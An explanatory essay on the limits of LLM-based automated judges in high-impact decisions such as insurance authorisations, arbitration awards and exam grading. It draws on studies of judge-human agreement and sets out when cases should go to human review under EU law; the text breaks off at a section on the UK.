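# Limits of automated judges in high-impact decisions: which cases should go to human review, and how to protect the reviewers

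## What automated judges are and which decisions they now touch

An automated judge is a model that gives a verdict or score on a case, a document or another model's output. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and engineers often call this use "LLM-as-a-judge". Much of the early work on these judges was about marking other models' answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Similar automated assessment now appears in health insurance and arbitration, where it can affect whether a person gets a treatment or wins a claim.

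High-impact decisions are those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as decisions about treatment, benefits, credit, employment, court judgments or physical safety. An automated verdict has sole authority over such a decision when it takes effect without review by a person who examines the case and can change the verdict. A clerk who can change verdicts but signs 300 in an afternoon without examining the cases does not meet this requirement, nor does a specialist who reads the whole file but can only add a comment.

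### The parts of a judge

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, that clearly shows all the usual parts. Surgical patients there send questions to AIVA, an AI assistant that answers from approved educational material, and a second model call grades AIVA's answers.

The case file is everything the judge receives. Here it contains the patient's question, AIVA's answer, the surgical procedure, the specialty where known, and excerpts from approved clinical guidance. The rubric is the rule the judge applies. The Mayo team turned its physicians' own review criteria into a decision tree, in which the judge first determines whether the question is within AIVA's scope. If it is, the judge assesses the quality of the answer; otherwise, it checks whether AIVA properly declined.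 The verdict is one of four labels: a good answer, a bad answer, a proper refusal or an improper engagement. The judge also gives its confidence (high, medium or low, which the software converts to a number) and its cited reasons, which consist of a short rationale and the guideline passage that supports it.

The cited reasons are the most useful part of the verdict for a reviewer, who can check them against the guideline. The confidence is also model output, so its reliability is unknown until someone compares it with results.

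### Grading, checking and deciding

The Mayo judge grades another model's output. It graded 1,285 exchanges from 112 patients after they had taken place, and did not affect AIVA's answers or anyone's care. Grading mistakes distort the estimate of AIVA's accuracy, which was 71.1% according to the judge and 72.2% according to the physicians. Such mistakes would affect patients only indirectly, if the hospital relied on the grades to keep a poor assistant in service.

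An automated judge affects people more directly when it checks draft decisions. A person or another program prepares the decision, and the judge compares it with the file and the rules before it goes out. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a missed fault is worse because a wrongful refusal then goes out with a second approval.

The remaining use is deciding a case, where the verdict is the outcome or the proposed outcome. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US body that administers private dispute resolution, offers software that analyses a construction dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises and issues the award, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which uses the same reasoning software to give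 one party a simulated decision for information only. Only the first product leads to a binding award. The stakes therefore depend more on who acts on the verdict, and what that person sees first, than on the product's name or the model inside it.

### Who has the last word in five fields

The largest current example is in medicine. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that it covers 13 services, including epidural injections for back pain. Providers must either obtain prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment, or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies run both processes. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) says their AI tools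 assess whether the treatment is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules.

*WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refused request, but sets no matching requirement for requests the companies approve in advance. The clinician works for the company, according to CMS's *WISeR provider fact sheet*, and the company can earn a share of the savings when a refusal stands. CMS tries to offset that incentive by auditing decisions, withholding or recovering payment when a provider or patient wins on appeal, and paying only once per patient and service, however often the provider resubmits. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, still concluded in May that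 WISeR's launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. That conclusion concerned the companies rather than their software, but it matters here because requiring a human to review every denial does not settle who employs the reviewer.

In law, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a tool that leaves the final decision to an arbitrator whose name the parties know. Both sides must opt in, and the tool takes only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can settle on documents alone. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties check the software's summaries of their claims and evidence but do not see its analysis of the key issues or the draft award. They can therefore catch a misstatement of their own case, but only the arbitrator can catch an error in the legal reasoning. As of March 2026 the tool had not produced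 its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises resolution 20–25% faster, but it gave the same figure in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it then to early testing.

Banks separate routine work from judgment more clearly. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* draws on July 2026 interviews with accounting advisers, including Gabe Nachand of Baker Tilly. Banks use AI to refresh a borrower's credit score, update the value of collateral and match terms across loan documents, while people decide how much money the bank sets aside for loans that may go bad. Only the matching of terms closely resembles a judge's work, and the reserve is an accounting figure for a whole portfolio, so this is a borderline example of a high-impact decision, whereas refusing credit to a named applicant would be a clear one.

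The AAA's arbitration tool does not yet cover employment disputes, but the AAA expects to extend it to consumer and employment law eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. If the present design carries over, a human arbitrator would also issue the award in dismissal cases. The AAA's guidance already requires independent human judgment and verification of AI outputs against trusted sources. The extension would still be a large step, because the AAA currently keeps the tool away from live witnesses and complex facts, and a dispute over why a manager dismissed someone may well depend on which witness the arbitrator believes.

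For safety, the Mayo judge is again the nearest example. It records the severity of any safety concern. Under its rubric, AIVA fails if it does not direct a patient with a listed emergency symptom to urgent help, or if it escalates needlessly. Physicians made the reference decisions in the study, and Collaco and colleagues recommend that physicians continue to oversee uncertain or safety-sensitive exchanges.

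### How to measure a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answer, and it can be high even when a judge is useless. If 90 of 100 draft decisions are sound and 10 are faulty, a judge that passes all 100 is 90% accurate but catches none of the faulty ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

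Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement between two raters, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. For the judge that passes everything, $P_o$ is 0.90 and $P_e$ is also 0.90 (1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10), so kappa is zero.

The Mayo study supplies a real case. Reduced to the question of whether AIVA handled the exchange correctly, its results were these:

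| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The physicians and the judge agreed on 1,200 of 1,285 exchanges, so the observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.934. Physicians marked 72.2% of exchanges correct and the judge marked 71.1% correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.722 × 0.711 + 0.278 × 0.289, or 0.594. Kappa is then 0.340 divided by 0.406, about 0.84. A widely used scale labels anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", but the label is only a convention.

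A better yardstick is how well people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three expert annotators scored each of 1,994 model answers, with an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of annotators. The Mayo figure is not directly comparable, because the tasks and references differ. At Mayo, two physicians rated each exchange independently, then settled any difference by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. Adjudication, the procedure for settling differing verdicts or recording them as unresolved, produces a cleaner reference than any single physician would.

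Han and colleagues also show why correlation is a poor substitute for agreement. In their illustration, a judge scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa, which measures agreement, is only 0.45. That may be tolerable for ranking answers, but if a pass mark decides who gets a treatment, scores that are too low lead to repeated wrongful refusals. Of the 54 models they tested, 36 passed the correlation test, and 27 reached the top tier when agreement was also considered.

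Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a judge gives 20 verdicts at 90% confidence and 18 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 14 are right, or 70%, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration describes the verdicts as a group, so it cannot be used to identify which of the 20 are wrong.

The last two measures depend on routing, the rule that determines whether an organisation accepts a verdict, looks for more evidence or sends the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases on which the organisation accepts the automated verdict. Selective error is the share of those accepted verdicts that are wrong. If the organisation accepts 80 verdicts out of 100 and 4 of them are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective error is 5%. With a stricter rule, it might accept 50, of which 1 is wrong. Coverage then falls to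 50% and selective error to 2%, but people have 50 cases to read instead of 20. Requiring more confidence before accepting a verdict reduces selective error only if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right.

Selective error, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, can be much lower than the share of bad responses that go unreviewed. If the Mayo Clinic had accepted every "correct" verdict and sent the rest to physicians, coverage would have been 71% and selective error 3.8% (35 of 913). But those 35 exchanges make up almost 10% of all the bad responses, and no physician would have looked at them.

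### An invented insurer and three triggers for review

A hypothetical health insurer handles 10,000 treatment requests a month and prepares a draft decision to approve or refuse each one. The case file contains the request, the patient record, the policy and the draft. An automated judge uses a rubric to check whether the record and the policy support the draft, then returns a verdict, its confidence and the passages it relied on.

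How much is at stake would depend on how often such an insurer refuses requests. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that real insurers refused between 2% and 25% of prior authorization requests in 2025. At those rates, an insurer that receives 10,000 requests a month would refuse between 200 and 2,500 of them.

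Suppose one of them concerns a spinal scan, which the policy covers after six weeks of physiotherapy. The draft refuses the scan on the ground that the patient has not completed the physiotherapy. Three kinds of event should send a case like this to a person.

An abstention is a judge's or human reviewer's explicit refusal to give a verdict. If the physiotherapy notes were an unreadable scan, for example, a judge that can abstain would return no verdict on the draft. Some judges cannot abstain. The Mayo judge must choose one of its four labels, and if the approved guidance doesn't cover a question, it may use the model's general knowledge and leave the guideline reference blank.

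A contradiction is a material conflict within the evidence, between a verdict and its evidence, or between verdicts on the same case. For example, a referral letter might describe a completed six-week course while a clinic's attendance log lists two sessions. A conflict is material if it could change the outcome, so two different spellings of a patient's street don't count.

A citation is unsupported if its source does not exist, does not say what the citation claims, or does not apply to the case. On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in which an AI tool had fabricated every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* describes the authorities as a mixture of fabricated and irrelevant ones, so checking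 only that each source exists might not have caught them all. At the insurer, such a check would miss the error if the draft cited the physiotherapy clause as requiring twelve weeks, because the clause exists and governs spinal scans but requires six.

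## Why an automated verdict should not settle a high-impact case alone

The argument against giving an automated judge sole authority has four premises:

1. A judge's average accuracy is weak evidence that it is right about one particular case.
2. Some of its errors come with high confidence, so people who check only the doubtful verdicts will miss them.
3. Different models tend to make the same errors, so a second model is not an independent check.
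4. Someone who loses a treatment, a job or a legal claim should get reasons, and a person should answer for the decision.

If these premises hold, a person has to examine the case and be able to change the outcome. Better models could weaken the premises about accuracy, confidence and shared errors, because those all concern mistakes, but the premise about reasons would apply even to a judge that was never wrong.

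### Average accuracy and the single case

The Mayo Clinic's judge, which grades an assistant's answers to surgical patients, is good evidence in favour of automated verdicts. It gave the same label, out of four, as the physicians in 1,196 of 1,285 exchanges (93.1%, kappa 0.852). Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 good answers that it wrongly failed and found that it was often stricter than the physicians. Half were relevant answers that it marked down because they did not address the patient's precise question, for instance about timing or technique. Such a mistake takes up a few minutes of a physician's time.

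The 35 bad responses that the judge passed matter more. In 23 of them, the assistant, AIVA, gave a wrong or incomplete answer and the judge rated it good. In seven, the judge treated a legitimate question as outside AIVA's scope and passed a poor response as a proper refusal. In the other five, AIVA answered a question it should have declined, and the judge accepted the answer as good.

Agreement also varied with the type of exchange. It was 94.1% for good answers but 84.9% for improper engagements, and because there were only 33 improper engagements, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 73% to 97%. The overall average of 93% is the best estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. Anyone with the case file knows more, and a hospital that knows an exchange is an improper engagement shouldn't apply the 93% figure to it.

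The Mayo task also suited a judge unusually well, because the judge had written criteria, approved guidance, and instructions that the team had refined on 132 simulated questions before using real ones. Collaco and colleagues cite another comparison, on questions from community health workers, in which the best of several judges matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria.

Averages can also make a judge look better than it is, because researchers often combine several people's scores into one label, such as the median, and measure how closely the judge matches it. Suppose three people score an answer 1, 3 and 5. A judge that gives it 3 matches the median, although no two people agreed. If researchers then compare how well the judge matches the median with how well the people match one another, the comparison favors the judge, because the median is easier to match than another person's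 score.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on three sets of software engineering material. Three people had scored each of 1,163 code summaries, six had scored each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code), and nine had scored each of 124 pieces of code for readability. To give people the same easy target, the researchers compared each rater with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

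| Material scored | People with one another | One person with the median of the rest | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, how well they explain why: all 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The same, 200 disputed messages only | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, how well they describe what changed: all 400 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Readability of code: all 124 pieces | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

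On the usual comparison, GPT-4 as the judge scores 0.75 at assessing whether a commit message explains the reason for a change, and people score 0.69. On the fairer comparison, GPT-4 scores slightly lower than people. Its lead on the disputed messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, and the remaining lead could be chance. In all nine of the study's comparisons, the best judge from the original research scored below the matched human figure, although the gap for readability could also be chance.

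Disputed items can also make an automated judge look misleadingly good compared with people. On the code summaries that divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo stayed 0.43 ahead of people even on the fairer comparison. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreements between the other two raters to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human gained a similar lead, 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. Because the summaries were selected for the two remaining raters' disagreements, those raters were bound to look bad on them, and any outsider would have looked better.

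He et al. also tried three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but none beat the original judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. The judges were scoring code summaries, so the size of these gaps may differ in high-impact decisions such as refusing a treatment. The headline figure is still a problem in those decisions because it mixes clear cases with disputed ones. In the study, the most disputed group made up between 3% and 50% of the items. People are more likely to appeal disputed cases, and He et al. recommend keeping human review for them.

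This limit applies to people as well as machines, since a surgeon's overall record is also weak evidence about one patient. According to the legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct outcome even in death penalty cases, and treats accuracy as a matter of keeping errors across all cases acceptably low. So the premise about averages supports only the narrower rule that an organisation should not rely on an overall average in cases it can already tell are harder than average.

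### Errors that look certain

An experiment with a Polish legal exam shows that an automated judge can make mistakes far from the borderline, which makes them harder to manage than if they were all close calls. The exam selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a set of facts. The pass mark is 50 out of 100, and a fundamental error disqualifies a candidate whatever the score.

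Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take a legal exam that required them to write a judgment. Unlike human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, but they had the same time limit, and the researchers did not know the case in advance. The official examining committee marked the three judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to another model, GPT-4o, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

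| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. The committee's best and worst scores were also 29 points apart, compared with five points for GPT-4o's.

The committee and GPT-4o disagreed much more on the use of legal provisions than on style and language. For style and language, worth 10 points, the committee gave the three judgments 7, 7 and 3, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. For the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, the committee gave every judgment zero, having found non-existent articles and real provisions applied to the wrong point. GPT-4o gave every judgment 28, even though it had the correct analysis available. The writing may partly explain GPT-4o's high marks, since the committee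 members said that at first glance they too had taken the judgments for legally sound.

A rule that sent borderline cases to human review would have failed in Karp and colleagues' experiment. Even if the rule had covered every score within 30 points of the pass mark, a person would have reviewed none of these cases, because the lowest score was 85. Karp and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o how confident it was, so the experiment can't show that its stated confidence was wrong.

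Three judgments are very few, and GPT-4o is an old model. All three judgments deserved to fail, so we also can't tell whether GPT-4o would have marked a good one higher. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Still, one clear failure is enough to show that a judge may not use the right answer even when it is in the file. Each organisation has to use its own cases to measure how often a current model fails this way.

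### Why a second model may not be a second opinion

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the first. How much that helps depends on whether the second judge catches the particular errors that the first one missed:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

Suppose that 1,000 of the hypothetical insurer's 10,000 monthly drafts are faulty, and that each of two judges misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are unrelated, only 10 faulty drafts get past both. If the second judge misses half of what the first missed, 50 get past. If they miss the same drafts, all 100 get past, and the second judge's approval only looks like added confirmation. Each judge misses 10% in all three cases, so the insurer can't find out which case it is in by testing them separately. It has to test the second judge on the drafts the first one missed.

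In the Mayo study, AIVA and its judge ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collaco and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results, and that overlap in the two systems' evidence could also lead to correlated errors. Using models from different companies may not prevent correlated errors. A UK parliamentary study, covered under abstentions below, found errors shared by all the configurations it tested.

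*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines how models converge when grading the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 models of varying size and price, from many companies, graded 15 essay answers. Every rater had the question, the official grading regulation, the reference answer and the candidate's essay.

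One answer, labelled C1, divided the examiners sharply. The question concerned when a company is bound by its directors' actions, and asked whether two other firms could claim money from it. The candidate correctly concluded that both could. The model answer relied on section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. The candidate discussed good faith but cited only the general rule in section 1023 and a provision on corporate purpose, not section 1023/1.

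The grading regulation gives an answer with a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but does not specify how to grade an answer that omits the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal and gave 1. Examiners B and C thought the candidate had made the point in substance, and gave 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models identified the missing section and rated the reasoning acceptable.

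The models' scores are within half a point of one another and close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near 5.3. An organisation that used disagreement between models to find difficult cases would have accepted this one as settled, even though its own experts' scores were seven points apart.

The larger group of 26 models showed a similar pattern. Examiner A gave C1 and two other answers with the same omission scores of 1, 1 and 2, and none of the models consistently scored them that low. Akarajaradwong and colleagues place 22 models in or near the range used by B and C, and three between that range and A's scores. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave C1 5.5. Over all 15 answers, the three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so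 nearly all of the models' apparent advantage in consistency came from cases the regulation did not address.

This is evidence of a shared reading, not necessarily of a shared error. B and C may have been right, and the strict reading had only one supporter. The study was also small, with 15 answers and one regulation, and the models had to give a score without reasoning at length or looking up the law. But the models' agreement did not mean that the question had only one reasonable answer, and adding more models would not have revealed the other. Choosing the judge that best matches the examiners' average would make this worse, because it favours whichever reading most of the examiners hold.

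Using several copies of a model as a panel has had mixed results. A study by He and colleagues tested two such methods, one in which agents negotiate a score and one that combines several ways of judging. Both did well on code readability, but neither consistently beat the single model it was built from.

People also share errors. Two doctors with the same training may overlook the same thing, and a reviewer who has already seen the machine's verdict is less independent. A human check is therefore worth having only if the reviewer works from the evidence and is free to disagree.

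### Reasons and a person who answers for them

Writing in 2020, Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one official took the trouble to look into the result. Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision.

Huq argues that human decisions are often as opaque as automated ones. A criminal court can be as baffling as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training. A hearing before an official can also be humiliating, particularly in a system that rushes through large numbers of welfare or criminal cases, and the official may dislike the applicant. Huq also argues that a machine's designers make many of the relevant judgments in advance, when they choose what it should predict and from what data. Those choices can serve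 as reasons, and they may be harder to adjust after the fact than a court's reasons.

Huq was writing mainly about systems that predict outcomes from past data, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Today's automated judges can also read the individual file and write an explanation. In the Thai study, the leading models correctly identified the missing section every time. A candidate could have used that explanation to contest the score, which might have been easier than contesting a bare mark from an examiner. If the only requirement is a written reason that someone can check, a machine can increasingly meet it.

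Answering for a decision is harder to automate than making it. The person affected may have new evidence, or may think that the rule should not apply to them. They need someone who can consider the objection, reopen the file and change the result, and who will face consequences for handling it badly. A model can generate a reply, but it holds no office and faces no such consequences.

An organisation can make its chief medical officer or head of lending answerable for every automated verdict. That person is then responsible for the error rate, which is useful, but a patient who wants to know why the insurer refused her scan still needs someone to look at her file.

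People design automated systems, choose their data and set their thresholds, so Huq suggests that disputes about human decisions are really about when people get involved. The timing matters because some errors are harder to undo than others. An insurer that wrongly charges a customer $40 can correct the mistake with a quick appeal and a refund, but if it wrongly refuses urgent surgery, an appeal may come too late. People therefore have the strongest claim to an answerable person when a decision goes against them and the organisation cannot fully undo the harm. In those situations, the answerable person has to examine the case before the verdict takes effect.

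### The case for letting machines decide

The most serious objection to this argument is that human decisions are often wrong too, sometimes more often than a machine's. Huq cites a study of domestic violence arraignments, which estimated that following a machine's forecasts instead of judges' own decisions could cut the rate of repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. Other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual. Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human choices and found far fewer.

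Huq therefore proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides matching its confidence to its accuracy, the tool must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. Huq adds that the standards for due process, privacy and equality still need working out. For someone wrongly refused a benefit, such a right could be more valuable than another hurried interview. But Huq considers machines unsuitable where there is too little past data, where there is no sound measure of what the system should predict, or where the decision has an ethical or normative component, as it does in many court cases.

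Andrew Keane Woods, another legal scholar, argues in *Robophobia* that people hold machines to an unfair standard. Woods says we should ask whether a machine does better than the present method, not whether it has flaws. *Robophobia* describes studies in which patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective, and others in which people thought less of doctors who used decision aids. If an organisation adds human review only because customers find it reassuring, some of those customers may get worse decisions.

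That is a good reason to test human review instead of assuming that it helps. It is a weaker argument for giving the machine sole authority, because an organisation can use a person and a machine together, as one of Woods's own examples shows. Tesla reported one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against a national figure of one per 492,000 miles. The numbers come from the company, and drivers may use the features on easier roads. But the cars also had a driver who was supposed to supervise, so the figures compare drivers with and without the machine's help.

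Whether a reviewer improves the results depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose that a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturns a share $s$ of the right ones. If the judge's error rate is $e$, review improves accuracy only when

$$e \times c > (1-e) \times s$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns 5% of right ones. If the judge is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the reviewer fixes 6 verdicts and spoils 4.5 on average, a small gain. If the judge is wrong in only 2, the same reviewer fixes 1.2 and spoils 4.9, so the review makes the results worse. This example illustrates Woods's concern and the reason to direct reviewers to cases with abstentions, contradictions or unsupported citations, provided that errors are more common there than in the rest.

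### What better judges would change

The premises about averages, confident errors and shared errors all depend on how often judges go wrong, and on which cases. As judges improve, their average performance becomes a better guide to a single case, provided they improve on difficult cases as well as easy ones. Confident errors also matter less if a judge's stated confidence reliably separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. An organisation that had confirmed both on its own cases could reasonably send fewer of them to human review. A rule that sent every verdict to a person would be hard to defend if that person made the results worse.

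A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it shares with other models may last longer than the rest. Each major update would therefore require a new test of whether a second model helps.

A better model would not resolve cases like C1, because they have no agreed answer. The regulation leaves open how much the missing section matters, so someone with authority over the exam has to decide that and apply the same reading to the next candidate. Someone must also be able to reopen a case and answer for the result, however low the error rate is. If the insurer's judge were wrong only once in 10,000 requests, the patient who made that request would still need someone with the power to approve her scan.

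## Where the law requires a person to decide

A patient's right to have a refused spinal scan considered by a person with the power to approve it depends on where she lives and her type of insurance. Some laws forbid automated refusals on medical grounds. Others allow them but let her demand human review afterwards, and some guarantee her only a statement of reasons. Anyone designing a system to route cases to reviewers needs to know what triggers each rule, what the reviewer must do, and whether a quick sign-off would be enough to comply.

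### What "solely" automated means in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of online credit applications and recruitment without any human intervention. The EU Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can violate it even if nobody objects.

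An organisation may automate the decision fully only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

A fully automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a health insurer cannot rely on the contract exception alone. Germany has such a law. Insurers there may automate a decision under an insurance contract when they grant the request. They may automate a refusal only when applying binding fee rules for treatment, and the customer can then ask for a person to intervene.

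Under joint guidelines that EU data protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each verdict as a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

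The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also worried that people would otherwise lack protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

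The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells verdicts to insurers or employers. If a customer's staff nearly always follow the verdict, the vendor may legally be the decision-maker, even though someone else signs the decision letter.

The court did not say how often staff can follow the automated judge's verdict before decisions count as solely automated, and the agreement rate alone is ambiguous. A reviewer who agrees with the automated judge in 98 cases out of 100 may be signing without reading, or may be reading carefully and finding that it is usually right. To show that its decisions are not solely automated, an organisation therefore needs evidence of what the reviewer examined as well as the agreement rate.

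### The proposed change to Article 22

As of December 2026, Article 22 is unchanged, but the EU is negotiating an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have turned the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made the contract exception available even when a person could have made the decision.

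The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, first rejected this change and then accepted part of it. Its February 2026 draft deleted the amendment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It had warned that the Commission's version could make automated decisions easier to justify where contracts are involved. In April, a compromise text restored a softer version of the amendment, according to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This version kept the prohibition and the individual right, but clarified when automation counts as "necessary" for a contract.

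The explanatory preamble to the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), clarifies in recital 38 that an organisation would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. The Council's draft negotiating mandate from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still included an amendment to Article 22 and kept the right to human intervention and the special limits on health data.

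The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects the Parliament to have one in February. The Parliament seems less inclined to loosen the rule. In June, its two lead committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

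If the Council's version became law, it would mainly change when a person gets involved. At present, a lender that could easily have staff decide loan applications will struggle to argue that full automation is necessary. The new wording would make that argument easier, and more applicants would deal with a person only after a refusal, and only if they asked to.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, so most of its duties apply to the system and only a few to individual cases. It imposes its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, help decide on promotion or dismissal, or determine access to public benefits. They also include tools that help a court, or an arbitrator in a comparable role, interpret facts and apply the law.

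Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs, usually for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

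Neither article generally requires a person to examine every case. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor its credit tool and step in when something looks wrong, while the tool itself refused applicants. The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR for those refusals. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, but a quick sign-off would violate it if the person lacked the training or authority to disagree.

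The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where two checks would be disproportionate. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

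Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force delayed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that bought a credit tool in November 2027 could use it for years without these duties.

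The hypothetical insurer might fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, whereas this insurer uses its judge to check treatment decisions. The entry on access to healthcare covers tools used by public authorities or on their behalf. A private insurer would need legal advice on whether either entry applied, but falling outside both would not exempt it from the GDPR.

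### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

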